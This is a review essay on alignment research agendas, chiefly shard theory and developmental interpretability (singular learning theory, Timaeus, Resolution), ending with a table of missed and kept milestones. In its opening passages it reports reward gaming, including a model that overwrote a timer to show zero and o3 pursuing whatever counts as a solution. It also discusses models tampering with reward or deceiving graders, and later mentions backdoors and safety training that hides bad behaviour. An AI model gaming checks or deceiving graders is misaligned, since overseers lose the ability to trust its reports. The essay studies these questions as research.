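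The same behaviour can also be read as evidence against shard theory. One commenter argued that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, really wants to "solve the task". He said it will do strange things that training never specifically rewarded, as long as they seem to count as a solution, and that its standard for a solution is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended. He doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could. But he expected that reinforcement might make sufficiently smart models at least partly seek whatever training selects for, which could be dangerous for much the same reasons. Another reader mentioned a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer to always show zero. It is hard to say whether that is gaming the task or tampering with the measurement.

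Turner has also withdrawn one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that early in training an agent won't know about reward, so its values will form around other things before it finds out. Language models, however, learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the first step. His diamond proposal has a similar weakness, since it relied on the AI coming to want diamonds before it understood its own training.

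Like Christiano, Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. Besides models' early knowledge of reward, he worries that they have read many stories in which smart AIs pursue reward and may come to imitate them. He also thinks alignment has turned out easier than he expected, which would make it easier to give a model any goal, including reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement won't produce a reward optimizer by itself.

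In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a reader thought the theory describes current language models fairly well but expected smarter systems to settle on a single goal, possibly reward, as they reflect on themselves. If so, the theory would stop holding when alignment matters most.

The written reasoning of current models does not show whether they want reward. Turner points out that a model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may instead be speaking loosely, imitating how people write about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

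The narrow claim of 2022 has therefore held up reasonably well, but less so Turner and Pope's hope that trainers could choose what a model values. Trainers have less choice than they hoped if training on thousands of graded tasks tends to produce a drive to satisfy whatever check is in place, even if that drive isn't aimed at reward itself. The result with the forget neurons suggests that trainers can contain such a drive, at least when they know some of its symptoms.

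Turner has published conditions under which he would accept that his prediction had failed, which makes it easier to check than most claims in this agenda. Someone would have to show that a system trained by ordinary reinforcement picks reward over the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of situations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. His own definition of a reward optimizer does not require such tampering, so a model that reliably preferred a high grade to a finished task but left the grading alone would fit the definition but would not meet his conditions for failure.

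## Developmental interpretability, 2023 to early 2024: the bet and its first tests

Turner's team looked for shards in a trained network, whereas developmental interpretability studies networks while they train. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach to developmental biology, in which researchers understand an animal by following its growth from the embryo.

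Hoogland and colleagues bet that much of a network's internal structure forms in distinct phase transitions, and that quantities from singular learning theory can detect these transitions. They expected enough of a network's knowledge to form this way that researchers could organise interpretability around the transitions, though they did not expect all of it to. Other researchers had already seen sudden changes in language models and in AlphaZero's chess knowledge. Hoogland and colleagues also hoped that different networks would go through the same transitions, much as every mouse grows the same organs.

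If the bet is right, interpretability researchers could use the measurements to decide when and where to look. At best, developers could stop a training run as a dangerous tendency such as deceptiveness began to form. Wentworth commented that this undersold the idea. People can forecast a network's behaviour between transitions, when it changes slowly, but those forecasts fail at the transitions.

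### What the learning coefficient measures

The learner in Watanabe's theory is Bayesian, which means that it updates the probability of every parameter setting as data arrive. Each region of settings around a good solution has a free energy, which for large n is roughly

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The region with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. The first term is the penalty for fitting the data badly, which grows in proportion to n. The penalty for complexity grows much more slowly, so the learner starts with simple solutions and moves to more accurate ones later.

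Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.45 and λ = 20. After 100 examples, B's better fit gives it an advantage of 100 × 0.05 = 5, but its extra complexity carries a penalty of 10 × log 100, or about 46, so the learner favours A. After 10,000 examples, the advantage is 500 and the penalty is only 92, so the learner favours B. The two are equal a little before 1,500 examples, and nearly all of the probability moves from A to B within a few hundred more, which is a phase transition in the theory's sense.

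The learning coefficient, λ, is easiest to understand with a single parameter w whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², it stays below a small tolerance ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4). The learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, so λ = 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second solution is simpler in the sense that w doesn't have to be set as precisely.

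Steepness does not affect λ. A loss of 100w² gives a narrower range than w², but the exponent is still 1/2. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, their values of λ add up, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is therefore half the number of parameters. In a neural network it is at most that and often less, because many changes to the parameters do not affect what the network does (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

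Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a version of λ for the neighbourhood of one trained solution and proposed a way to estimate it. Starting from the trained weights w*, their algorithm takes many small steps that combine gradient descent, random noise and a pull back towards w*. It records the loss along the way and calculates

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the way − loss at w*)

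where β, normally set to 1/log n, controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. If many nearby settings work almost as well as w*, the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low. In the one-parameter examples, without the pull, the average rise is exactly 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula returns 1/2 and 1/4.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by successive grids of weights, because the true coefficient is known for these. It was accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. For most other networks the true coefficient is unknown, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling is not guaranteed to converge. If the pull is too weak, the algorithm may move away to a better solution, and if the steps are too large, the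 estimate can diverge. Calibration is still a problem. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), settings chosen in advance did not transfer to a different network, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, which a true coefficient can't be.

### The plan of July 2023 and its risks

Hoogland and colleagues gave themselves six months for "sanity checks". They planned to:

- finish analysing transitions in a toy model that they could largely work out by hand;
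- do the same for induction heads, a known mechanism in small language models;
- build a library of further examples, from vision to code, in which they would detect the transitions, sort the weights by their role in each one, and compare the results with structures already known in the finished networks.

They promised papers and an extended update, and said that by the end they should have a clear idea of whether the approach "has legs". They set no date for a second phase, which would build measures that reveal more about each structure.

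Hoogland and colleagues also listed four ways the agenda could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure forming gradually, or too frequent for anyone to pick out the important ones. They might be so large that each one meant reinterpreting the whole network, though the researchers thought existing evidence counted against this, since networks can often learn well even when training is allowed to change them in only a few directions. Finally, the structures might be too isolated to combine into an account of the finished model. Naming these failures in advance was unusually helpful, but the list included no thresholds, such as what share of structure would have to form gradually for transitions to count as too rare.

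When Timaeus announced itself that October, it called the first of these failures the strongest criticism it knew: nobody could yet say how common transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment. It also warned that progress on the theory might speed up AI capabilities, and promised to have procedures for handling that risk by the end of the research sprint. A $142,000 grant paid for the work. Timaeus planned to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went as expected, so it had a financial reason to report a good result.

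### Pentagons and hexagons

The toy model compresses several inputs into fewer numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studied a version that compresses six inputs, only one active at a time, into two numbers. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane. It has 18 parameters, two for each arrow and six offsets. In good solutions, the arrows form a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

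Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so only 17 of the 18 directions in which the parameters can move affect it, and λ is 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its offset can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 14/2 = 7. The pentagon is simpler, but its loss is higher, at 0.069 compared with 0.048 for the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues used the free-energy formula to calculate that a Bayesian learner should switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. They then sampled from the learner's probabilities, using ten datasets of each size, and found the switch between 600 and 700. The match is impressive because the formula is only guaranteed to hold in the limit of infinite data. But λ was a simple count of directions in this comparison, so it did not test the stranger cases, like w⁴, that distinguish the theory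 from ordinary statistics.

Ordinary training also moved in steps. Chen and colleagues started networks near a four-sided solution and trained them on 1,000 examples. The loss plateaued at the levels of known solutions, and the estimated λ rose each time the loss dropped. They proposed that every such transition in training has a "Bayesian antecedent", a transition of the Bayesian learner between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

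In training, however, they never saw the jump from pentagon to hexagon that they had confirmed for the Bayesian learner. The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur in training, so this result doesn't refute it. But it does mean that one can't tell from the free-energy formula alone which changes to expect in a real training run.

A reader had asked in the comments on the July post whether researchers could detect a transition before it happens. Murfet replied that in the toy model the learning coefficient seemed to show earlier than the loss that a transition was under way, but he didn't know whether that would be early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form.

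### Skalse's criticism

In November 2023 Joar Skalse, who had attended a workshop on singular learning theory in June, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory's supporters were overselling it. Skalse (2023) focused on generalisation, the ability to do well on new data. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and then read new ones, although its parameters could also fit the same images in countless ways that would not help it read others. Supporters explained this by suggesting that learning favours solutions with a low λ, that these are simple functions, and that simple functions generalise.

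Skalse denied that a low λ has to mean a simple function. He imagined a learner with 15 parameters that fits curves of the form

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The sensible guess from the single data point (1, 1) is f(x) = 1. Skalse claimed that f(x) = x⁴ has the lower λ because a product of many parameters can equal zero in many ways. By this argument, the learner would prefer the more complicated curve.

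The example doesn't quite work as written. To match either curve over a range of x, the learner has to get five coefficients right, and each adds 1/2 to λ whether it is one parameter or a product of several. Both curves therefore have λ = 5/2, and x⁴ gains only from a smaller term that the short version of the formula leaves out. But it is easy to repair with powers in place of products. For

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂²x³ + θ₃³x² + θ₄⁴x + θ₅⁵

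λ is about 1.14 for x⁴ and 1.54 for the constant 1. Skalse's general point stands, and Murfet accepted it in his reply without settling which curve had the lower λ in the original.

Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but that it did not explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He had met people who believed that it did, and he called Skalse's criticism of the way supporters had presented the theory fair. He thought the theory was valuable for understanding transitions and the structures that emerge from them, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

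Other replies defended more of the theory. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* pointed out that λ already depends on how parameters map to functions, which Skalse had said the theory left out, and that a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n. Another defender argued that in real networks simple functions do tend to have a low λ. For example, if a network that draws a curve from straight pieces lines up two neighbouring pieces, the joint between them can slide without changing the curve. Skalse thought this was probably true of neural networks, but objected that it is an extra assumption and that anyone who grants it can explain generalisation without the theory.

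Skalse also saw little use in results that assume unlimited data, since older theories already explain why learners generalise in that case. Murfet answered that only experiments can show how much data is enough, and cited the toy model, where the formula worked with a few hundred examples. But that model has only 18 parameters, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* later argued that the formula's errors could be enormous for networks with very many parameters and a realistic amount of data.

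Skalse considered Bayesian learning and gradient descent similar in practice, so the difference between them didn't trouble him. Murfet thought the difference was probably larger than Skalse believed. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed the July post, agreed with Murfet that the link between the two was missing, along with an account of what makes neural networks special. She found the agenda one of the most interesting in the field, but would have centred it on generalisation instead of transitions. Her reason was that alignment depends on whether what a model learns in training carries over to new situations, which was the question on which the theory had the least to offer.

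### Stages that the loss curve hides

The induction-heads milestone led to a test on transformers. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text, and a second transformer with about 50,000 parameters on regression problems. In each problem, the smaller model received input-output pairs from a hidden linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input.

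They estimated the local learning coefficient at many points in training and looked for plateaus, where the curve briefly levels off. They used these plateaus as the boundaries between stages, and only then looked for changes in behaviour or structure to match each stage.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps 0–900: predicts the next word from the current one alone | Steps 0–1,000: learns to guess zero every time |
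| 2 | To 6,500: learns common short phrases | To 40,000: learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| 3 | To 8,500: first part of the induction mechanism forms; λ̂ falls | To 126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs; λ̂ falls |
| 4 | To 17,000: induction heads complete the mechanism | To 320,000: gets still worse on them as more weights shrink to zero; λ̂ falls |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

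Induction heads let a model reuse what it has just read. If a story mentions "Mrs Dalloway" once, a model with induction heads predicts "Dalloway" the next time it reads "Mrs". Other researchers had discovered these heads by studying the internal parts of models. Without looking for induction heads specifically, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found the period of training in which they form. The loss curve doesn't show all the boundaries between such periods, and in the regression model, standard measures of the loss surface's curvature didn't show them clearly either.

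Eight of the ten stages matched something the researchers could interpret, and other training runs gave similar divisions. However, the researchers chose what to measure in each model, and most periods of early training will contain some change if one tries enough measures. A stricter test would be to predict what happens in a stage before looking. The researchers also did not show that changes in the loss surface cause the changes in the model.

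The falls in λ̂ also need explaining. In the usual theoretical account, as in the toy model, a learner moves to more complex solutions because they have a lower loss. The free-energy formula allows λ to fall if the loss stays the same or improves, but it doesn't explain why the learner had the extra complexity in the first place. In the regression model, part of the answer may be that many weights shrink to zero and stop mattering. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues called a full explanation an open problem.

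The measurements also required a lot of computation. Estimating the coefficient throughout the language model's training took about 200 hours on a high-end processor. Sampling less later reduced this to about two hours per run on other hardware.

### The report after four months

Timaeus published its first progress report in February 2024, close to the six-month deadline set in July. It named two main uncertainties. The first was whether anyone could measure the theory's central quantities in large networks and whether its predictions hold for realistic models. The second was whether structure forms in phase transitions. Timaeus said its research had "significantly reduced" both uncertainties and that it was now substantially more confident.

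On the first question, its main evidence was the accurate estimates in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. It said there was a good chance of extending them to much larger nonlinear models. This was still mostly a hope, because mathematicians already know the answers for linear networks.

The answer to the second question led Timaeus to change its bet modestly. The transitions in the transformers were not necessarily fast (the regression model's second stage lasted 39,000 steps), so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages". It now expected enough important structure to form in discrete stages for the approach to be viable. The July post had defined transitions by Watanabe's mathematics, which doesn't require them to happen within a few training steps. But it had also argued that they would be easy to spot, and Wentworth's case for watching them depended on their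 being sudden.

The new wording also makes one of the four failures harder to recognise. Stages that run from one plateau to the next cover the whole of training, so every structure forms during some stage, even if it forms gradually. The test then depends on whether the boundaries mark something important, and two small models are too little evidence to tell.

Timaeus had completed the toy model, in a special case, and the work on induction heads. It reported neither a library of examples from vision to code nor a sorting of weights by role. The papers by Lau and Chen and their colleagues were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched, so the transformer study was the main new result of the four months. That is good progress for a team of six with funding until October, but it supports "promising in small models" better than Timaeus's claim to have "validated the basic premises"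 of the agenda.

Timaeus then set new dates in the report. It planned to devote most of its work in 2024 to automated circuit discovery, which means building tools that find where a structure forms, what it does and how it connects to others, without a manual search. It expected "by mid-year to have some idea" of whether this was feasible, aimed to analyse GPT-2 by the end of the year, and promised another update in late May. The GPT-2 aim is easy to check, but the feasibility goal is not, because almost any result would give a team "some idea".

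Timaeus added two longer projects. The first would study how a model's internal structures affect its predictions when its inputs change, which bears on the question Kosoy wanted at the centre. It might also lead to tools for mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's method from 2022. The second would study which solutions training tends to favour, including goal-directed and power-seeking ones. Hoogland told AXRP in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024) that by November Murfet's group was concentrating on the theory while Timaeus turned to applications and the largest models.

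## Developmental interpretability since 2024: larger models and a broader set of aims

In its report on 2024, published early the next year, Timaeus claimed much more than it had after its first four months. It said that its papers had verified key predictions of singular learning theory and that it could now measure models with billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It also said that it had spread its research so that some would yield benefits soon and some only after several years. The papers support the claim about predictions, but only in small models. They show that measuring larger models is computationally feasible, but not that the measurements are accurate.

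### Predictions in small models

The predictions Timaeus listed were that networks learn in stages, that each stage corresponds to some pattern in the training data, and that changes in the local geometry of the loss reveal the stages. Some of its evidence came from transformers trained on regression problems. When the training data contained only a few different tasks, the model memorised them. When there were many, it learned a general method. With an intermediate number, it learned the general method first and later switched to memorising. The free-energy formula accounts for this, because memorising gives a lower loss but is more complex, and the complexity grows with the number of tasks. But other researchers had already observed the switch, so the theory explained it only after the fact.

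A better test came from refining the local learning coefficient, which gives a single number for a whole network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, let only one part of the network wander from its trained weights and could choose which text to calculate the loss on:

λ̂(V, q′) = nβ · (average loss on q′ while only V moves − loss on q′ at w*)

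Here V is the part, q′ is the chosen text (such as computer code), and the other symbols mean the same as before. They applied this to the 16 attention heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Wang and colleagues followed each head's coefficient through training and used a standard algorithm to group the curves by shape. The groups matched the types of head the researchers had identified by other means. In the second layer, the coefficient ended low for heads that match brackets or copy repeated phrases and high for heads that had memorised many common phrases, as one would expect from a measure of complexity.

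Wang and colleagues also predicted that induction heads would have a higher coefficient on code, where names and syntax often repeat, and that heads specialised in phrases rare in code would have a lower one. Both predictions were right. The model's two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. They then disabled each head in turn. Losing the head with the higher value did the most harm to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, as expected if that head had partly specialised in code.

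Wang and colleagues warned that they could trust the order of their estimates but not the values. They also wrote that they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the curves developed. This is good evidence for the developmental part of the agenda's foundational bet, but it comes from one small architecture.

### From stages of training to responses to data

Timaeus next wanted to measure how each part of a network responds to particular patterns in its data. It planned to finish work on this measure, called susceptibility, around April 2025, and *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented it that month.

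A susceptibility estimates how a part of the network would change if the training data shifted slightly, for example towards legal text. Calculating it does not require retraining. As with the learning coefficient, the researchers let the weights wander a little and record the losses. For a single word or piece of a word, the susceptibility of a head is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is the rise in the average loss when only that head's weights move, ℓ is the loss on the word, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance.

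Suppose three small changes to a head raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2 units, and raise the loss on a repeated name by 0, 3 and 6. The differences between the two are 0, 2 and 4, their covariance with the average loss is 4/3, and χ is −4/3. The changes worsen the prediction of this name more than predictions in general, so the head probably helps to predict it. If the same changes had lowered the loss on the name by 0, 1 and 2, χ would be +4/3, which suggests that the head normally makes that prediction worse.

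Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of the same kind of 3-million-parameter model, using 20,000 words or word pieces from each of several datasets. The largest pattern of variation in the susceptibilities explained 95% of the total in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mostly tracked where words begin and end.

The second pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it was much more informative about the heads. It had a positive sign for all five heads in the known induction circuit and a negative sign for the other eleven. If the signs were random, a perfect split in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 times. The same split appeared in all four models trained from different random starting points.

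This is progress towards automated circuit discovery, the goal Timaeus had planned to spend most of 2024 on. However, Wang and colleagues had already mapped the induction circuit with other techniques, so Baker and colleagues knew what to look for. The third pattern better shows what happens when the answer is less clear. It picked out five heads, three of which earlier work had linked to matching brackets, and Baker and colleagues were less sure what the pattern meant.

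Timaeus had also aimed to analyse GPT-2 by the end of 2024. It ran its estimator on the smallest version, but its report on the year describes no circuits found there and lists new techniques for finding circuits among its hopes for 2025.

The two longer projects announced in early 2024 changed more. "Structural generalisation", the study of how a model's internal structure affects its predictions on unfamiliar inputs, became the rationale for the whole agenda. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, which shapes the model's internal structure and therefore how the model generalises. Susceptibilities address part of this by measuring how changes in the data affect each component.

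The other project, the "geometry of program synthesis", was about which algorithms training tends to favour. In early 2025 Timaeus planned papers on idealised learners, including a smooth version of Turing machines, in which a program can change by tiny amounts. In the most ambitious case, it expected to read a program's loops, variables and error correction directly from the geometry of the loss. The measurements on trained language models are far coarser. They sort attention heads and words into groups but do not recover the steps of an algorithm.

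Susceptibilities also changed the agenda's method, because researchers can calculate them from a finished model without any record of its training. Timaeus acknowledged in a footnote to its report that some uses of singular learning theory do not involve development, though it said that development remained central. If the tools work on finished models, the agenda depends less on its original claim that structure forms in recognisable stages.

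### Billions of parameters

The practical obstacle to all these measurements is sampling around the trained weights. Timaeus reported that anyone able to train a model could also sample around it, and that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results, even for large models. It had also made sampling less sensitive to its settings by borrowing techniques from modern training algorithms.

The most useful published check concerns influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on one example would change if another example counted for more in training. The classical method has to invert the Hessian, a table of the loss surface's curvature. In a neural network many directions are flat, so inverting the table amounts to dividing by zero, and researchers have to rely on approximations. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*,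 avoided the Hessian by sampling:

influence of example i on example j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples as the weights wander. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, more training on i should lower the loss on j.

Kreer and colleagues tested this on a network of about 2 million parameters that classifies small photographs. They retrained it many times on random subsets of the images and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. Over five repetitions, the new method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical method. But EK-FAC did better when they fine-tuned a language model with 14 million parameters. They attributed this to the greater difficulty of sampling in language models.

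For larger language models, they focused on computing time and memory. On the largest ones they tested, their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of memory, though EK-FAC had been about five times faster on the small image network. The advantage is greatest for tracing influences between individual words. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method connected "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links look sensible, but they don't show that the method correctly predicts the effects of retraining, and checking that would take too much computation because a model of that size would have to be retrained many times.

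The sampling has the same weaknesses here as it does for the learning coefficient. Kreer and colleagues noted that nobody has a rigorous way to choose two settings that help define what their method measures. In the image experiments, the results hardly changed over a wide range of settings, but Baker and colleagues also called the effect of such settings on susceptibilities poorly understood. Their method also needs separate samples for every component, and they estimated its computing requirements only for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Timaeus had good reason to believe it could run these calculations on large models, but less reason to believe the results would be right.

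Timaeus had planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions. In 2026, Resolution, which absorbed Timaeus, still described the work as having practical applications "at billion-parameter scale", which is far smaller than leading models.

There is no public evidence that the refined coefficient, susceptibilities or Bayesian influence functions have changed how any developer trains or evaluates a frontier model. In early 2025, Timaeus aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for such models within 6 to 12 months. Resolution's founders, several of whom had led Timaeus, wrote in 2026 that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They had good reason to report a success, so their statement is close to an admission that Timaeus missed its target.

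### An evaluation based on understanding

In 2024, Timaeus asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $670,000 to spend over eight months. In its proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, it planned to study why safety training can hide a bad behaviour instead of removing it, detect backdoors, and analyse jailbreaks that overwhelm a model with examples. It would then combine the results in an evaluation that examines how a model produces its answers as well as whether they are correct. This evaluation, which Timaeus expected to complete by August 2025, was supposed to be the clearest test of the agenda's practical value.

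Adam Gleave of FAR AI, who disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally, praised the team in a comment but remained sceptical of this type of theory. He had seen elegant approximations of neural networks turn out to explain little. If the approach was a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognise this and move on.

The proposal raised $80,680, about 12% of the request. Timaeus decided to start with the evaluation, which it called "singular psychometrics", in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Two models might get the same score on a benchmark, one because it can solve the problems and the other because it saw the answers in training. Timaeus hoped that the local learning coefficient would tell them apart. It said that scaling the coefficient to billions of parameters had removed the main obstacle. It also said that it was on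 track to finish by the end of March 2025 and would share a final update in April.

That update came in August 2026, some 16 months late. In it, Hoogland (2026) explained that Timaeus had not published singular psychometrics because other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made the project less valuable. His example was item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Some of the remaining ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a compression paper that the UK institute funded. The institute and Timaeus had also planned a second project, on how far someone could compress a model's weights to steal them, and the paper's subject suggests that it drew on that work too.

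Competition is a fair reason to drop a paper, but Timaeus has not said whether the coefficient could distinguish memorising from generalising. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the idea failed or the researchers lost interest.

The other projects had mixed results. Timaeus never built a backdoor detector, though Hoogland reports that someone else detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function. Timaeus also dropped the study of jailbreaks, but later investigated related questions in another paper. The work on safety training led to *You Are What You Eat* and to experiments on choosing training data. Hoogland attributed the changes partly to the funding shortfall and partly to new priorities. The shortfall can't fully explain them, because Timaeus had about $2.5 million from other sources for 2025.

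### Changing the data to change the model

The work published in 2026 goes in two directions. One is to find more structure in a model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to group words in context and reported 510 interpretable groups in a language model with 14 million parameters. Of these, 50.8% matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a common tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler parts. This agreement between two very different methods suggests that both detect something real. The unmatched groups could be structure that autoencoders miss, or they could look meaningful to people but play little role in the model's computation. The same groups remained coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but this is easier than discovering new groups in the larger models.

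If a susceptibility predicts how a change in the data will affect a model's structure, researchers can also work backwards from a desired structure to data that would encourage it. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Murfet, tested this on the induction circuit. They gave more or less weight to training examples according to the second pattern that Baker and colleagues had found, and the circuit formed earlier or later, as they intended. The link between the pattern and the circuit is therefore more than a correlation. By targeting the algorithms' learning coefficients, they could also choose which of two bracket-checking algorithms a network learned in an artificial task.

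Both tests use small systems, and the researchers changed the data only once, at the start of training. They plan to adjust it continuously in later work. A footnote in *Patterning* also states the assumption that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. Murfet had discussed this assumption with Joar Skalse in 2023. The experiments suggest that it is good enough in these cases, but there is still no general account of when it holds.

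Hoogland connects the project with reducing biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. That would bring the project much closer to the way developers train chatbots. In 2026 he also recommended funding an outside project on training guided by interpretability. He worried that harmful structure may be hard to remove once it has formed, in which case preventing it would work much better. He cited gradient routing, which Turner's group developed, as evidence that small teams could make progress in this area. Researchers from both agendas are now trying to control what a model learns during training. Turner's group chooses which weights an example may change, while Wang and Murfet choose the examples.

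Interest in the theory seems to be spreading. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites the work on susceptibilities. Judging by its funders, which include the US National Science Foundation, Amazon and Google, the paper comes from outside Timaeus.

### Resolution

By August 2026 Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit based in Berkeley. The nonprofit launched as Sequent, but two weeks later Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a startup already had that name. One meaning of the new name is the resolution of singularities, a way to rewrite complicated geometric shapes in simpler coordinates.

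The partnership that began with an unfinished evaluation led to a much larger joint organisation, Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, founded it with Murfet, who was Timaeus's head of research. The other founders were Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team, and Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus. 80,000 Hours introduces Irving as Resolution's chief scientist in its interview with him.

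Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well in situations nobody can control. It plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It also plans to pursue several theories at once, including game theory and the heuristic arguments that ARC studies, and to use AI systems to speed up the research. The founders wrote that all of these approaches could fail and that they were not confident automation would work in time.

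They also gave singular learning theory a narrower role. They think it may provide the "knobs" for influencing what a model learns, by showing when to intervene, but it can't determine what the model's behaviour should be. They hope to determine that through scalable oversight, a set of methods, such as having two AI systems debate each other, for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. This claim is more modest than the hopes of 2023, but more plausible. It also means that Resolution could remain viable even if Timaeus's original bet fails.

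In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's leaders say they aim to speed up progress towards alignment that people can trust, or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they would be free to say so loudly if they found only obstacles. They have not said what evidence would persuade them that a particular approach had failed, or when they expect to have it.

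## How the four agendas set milestones

Researchers in all four agendas have made promises that readers can now compare with the results. A promise helps readers judge an agenda's foundational bet only if outsiders can tell whether the researchers kept it, and if keeping it would have been harder had the bet been wrong.

The table covers thirteen of the clearest promises. Some of the dates are approximate because the researchers wrote things like "in the coming months".

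| Milestone | Promised for | Could outsiders check it? | Outcome by October 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heuristic explanations** | | | | |
| Significant progress on defining explanations and detecting anomalies | Mid-2023 | No | Nothing on ARC's publication list until mid-2024 | Kept the plan, then changed method in 2025 |
| Matching sampling on random networks | First half of 2026 | Yes | Published with proofs in May 2026 | Opened a contest on deeper networks |
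| Learning whether the technical bet has failed | 2027 | Not yet, since ARC named no deciding result | Pending | None yet |
| **Natural abstractions** | | | | |
| Efficient algorithms that extract abstractions | First half of 2022 | Yes | Missed | Returned to theory |
| A shared roadmap and tools for the field | About the end of 2026 | Partly | Wentworth largely gave up hope in 2024 | Planned to do more of the work himself, with Lorell |
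| An image editor built on natural latents | No date | Only through Wentworth's report | Worked poorly and taught the pair little | Tried fluid mechanics |
| A proof linking two definitions of a natural latent | No date | Yes | First proof failed; a valid one came in August 2026 | Accepted the correction and published a partial repair |
| **Shard theory** | | | | |
| Redirecting the maze mouse with small edits | No date, but readers gave odds beforehand | Partly | Partial control | Moved to language models |
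| Steering that is a big deal for language models | No date | Partly | Many follow-up papers, but no advantage over prompting on the updated Gemini | Moved to training methods |
| **Developmental interpretability** | | | | |
| Checks on a toy model, induction heads and a library of examples | Early 2024 | Yes | The first two done, no library reported | Spoke of "stages" that need not be fast |
| An analysis of GPT-2 | End of 2024 | Yes | Coefficient estimated, no circuits reported | Moved to susceptibilities |
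| An evaluation of how models reach their answers | August 2025 | Yes | Never published | Used some of the ideas in a compression paper |
| Safety improvements for frontier models | Early 2026 at the latest | Yes | No public evidence of any | Joined Resolution, which gives the theory a narrower role |

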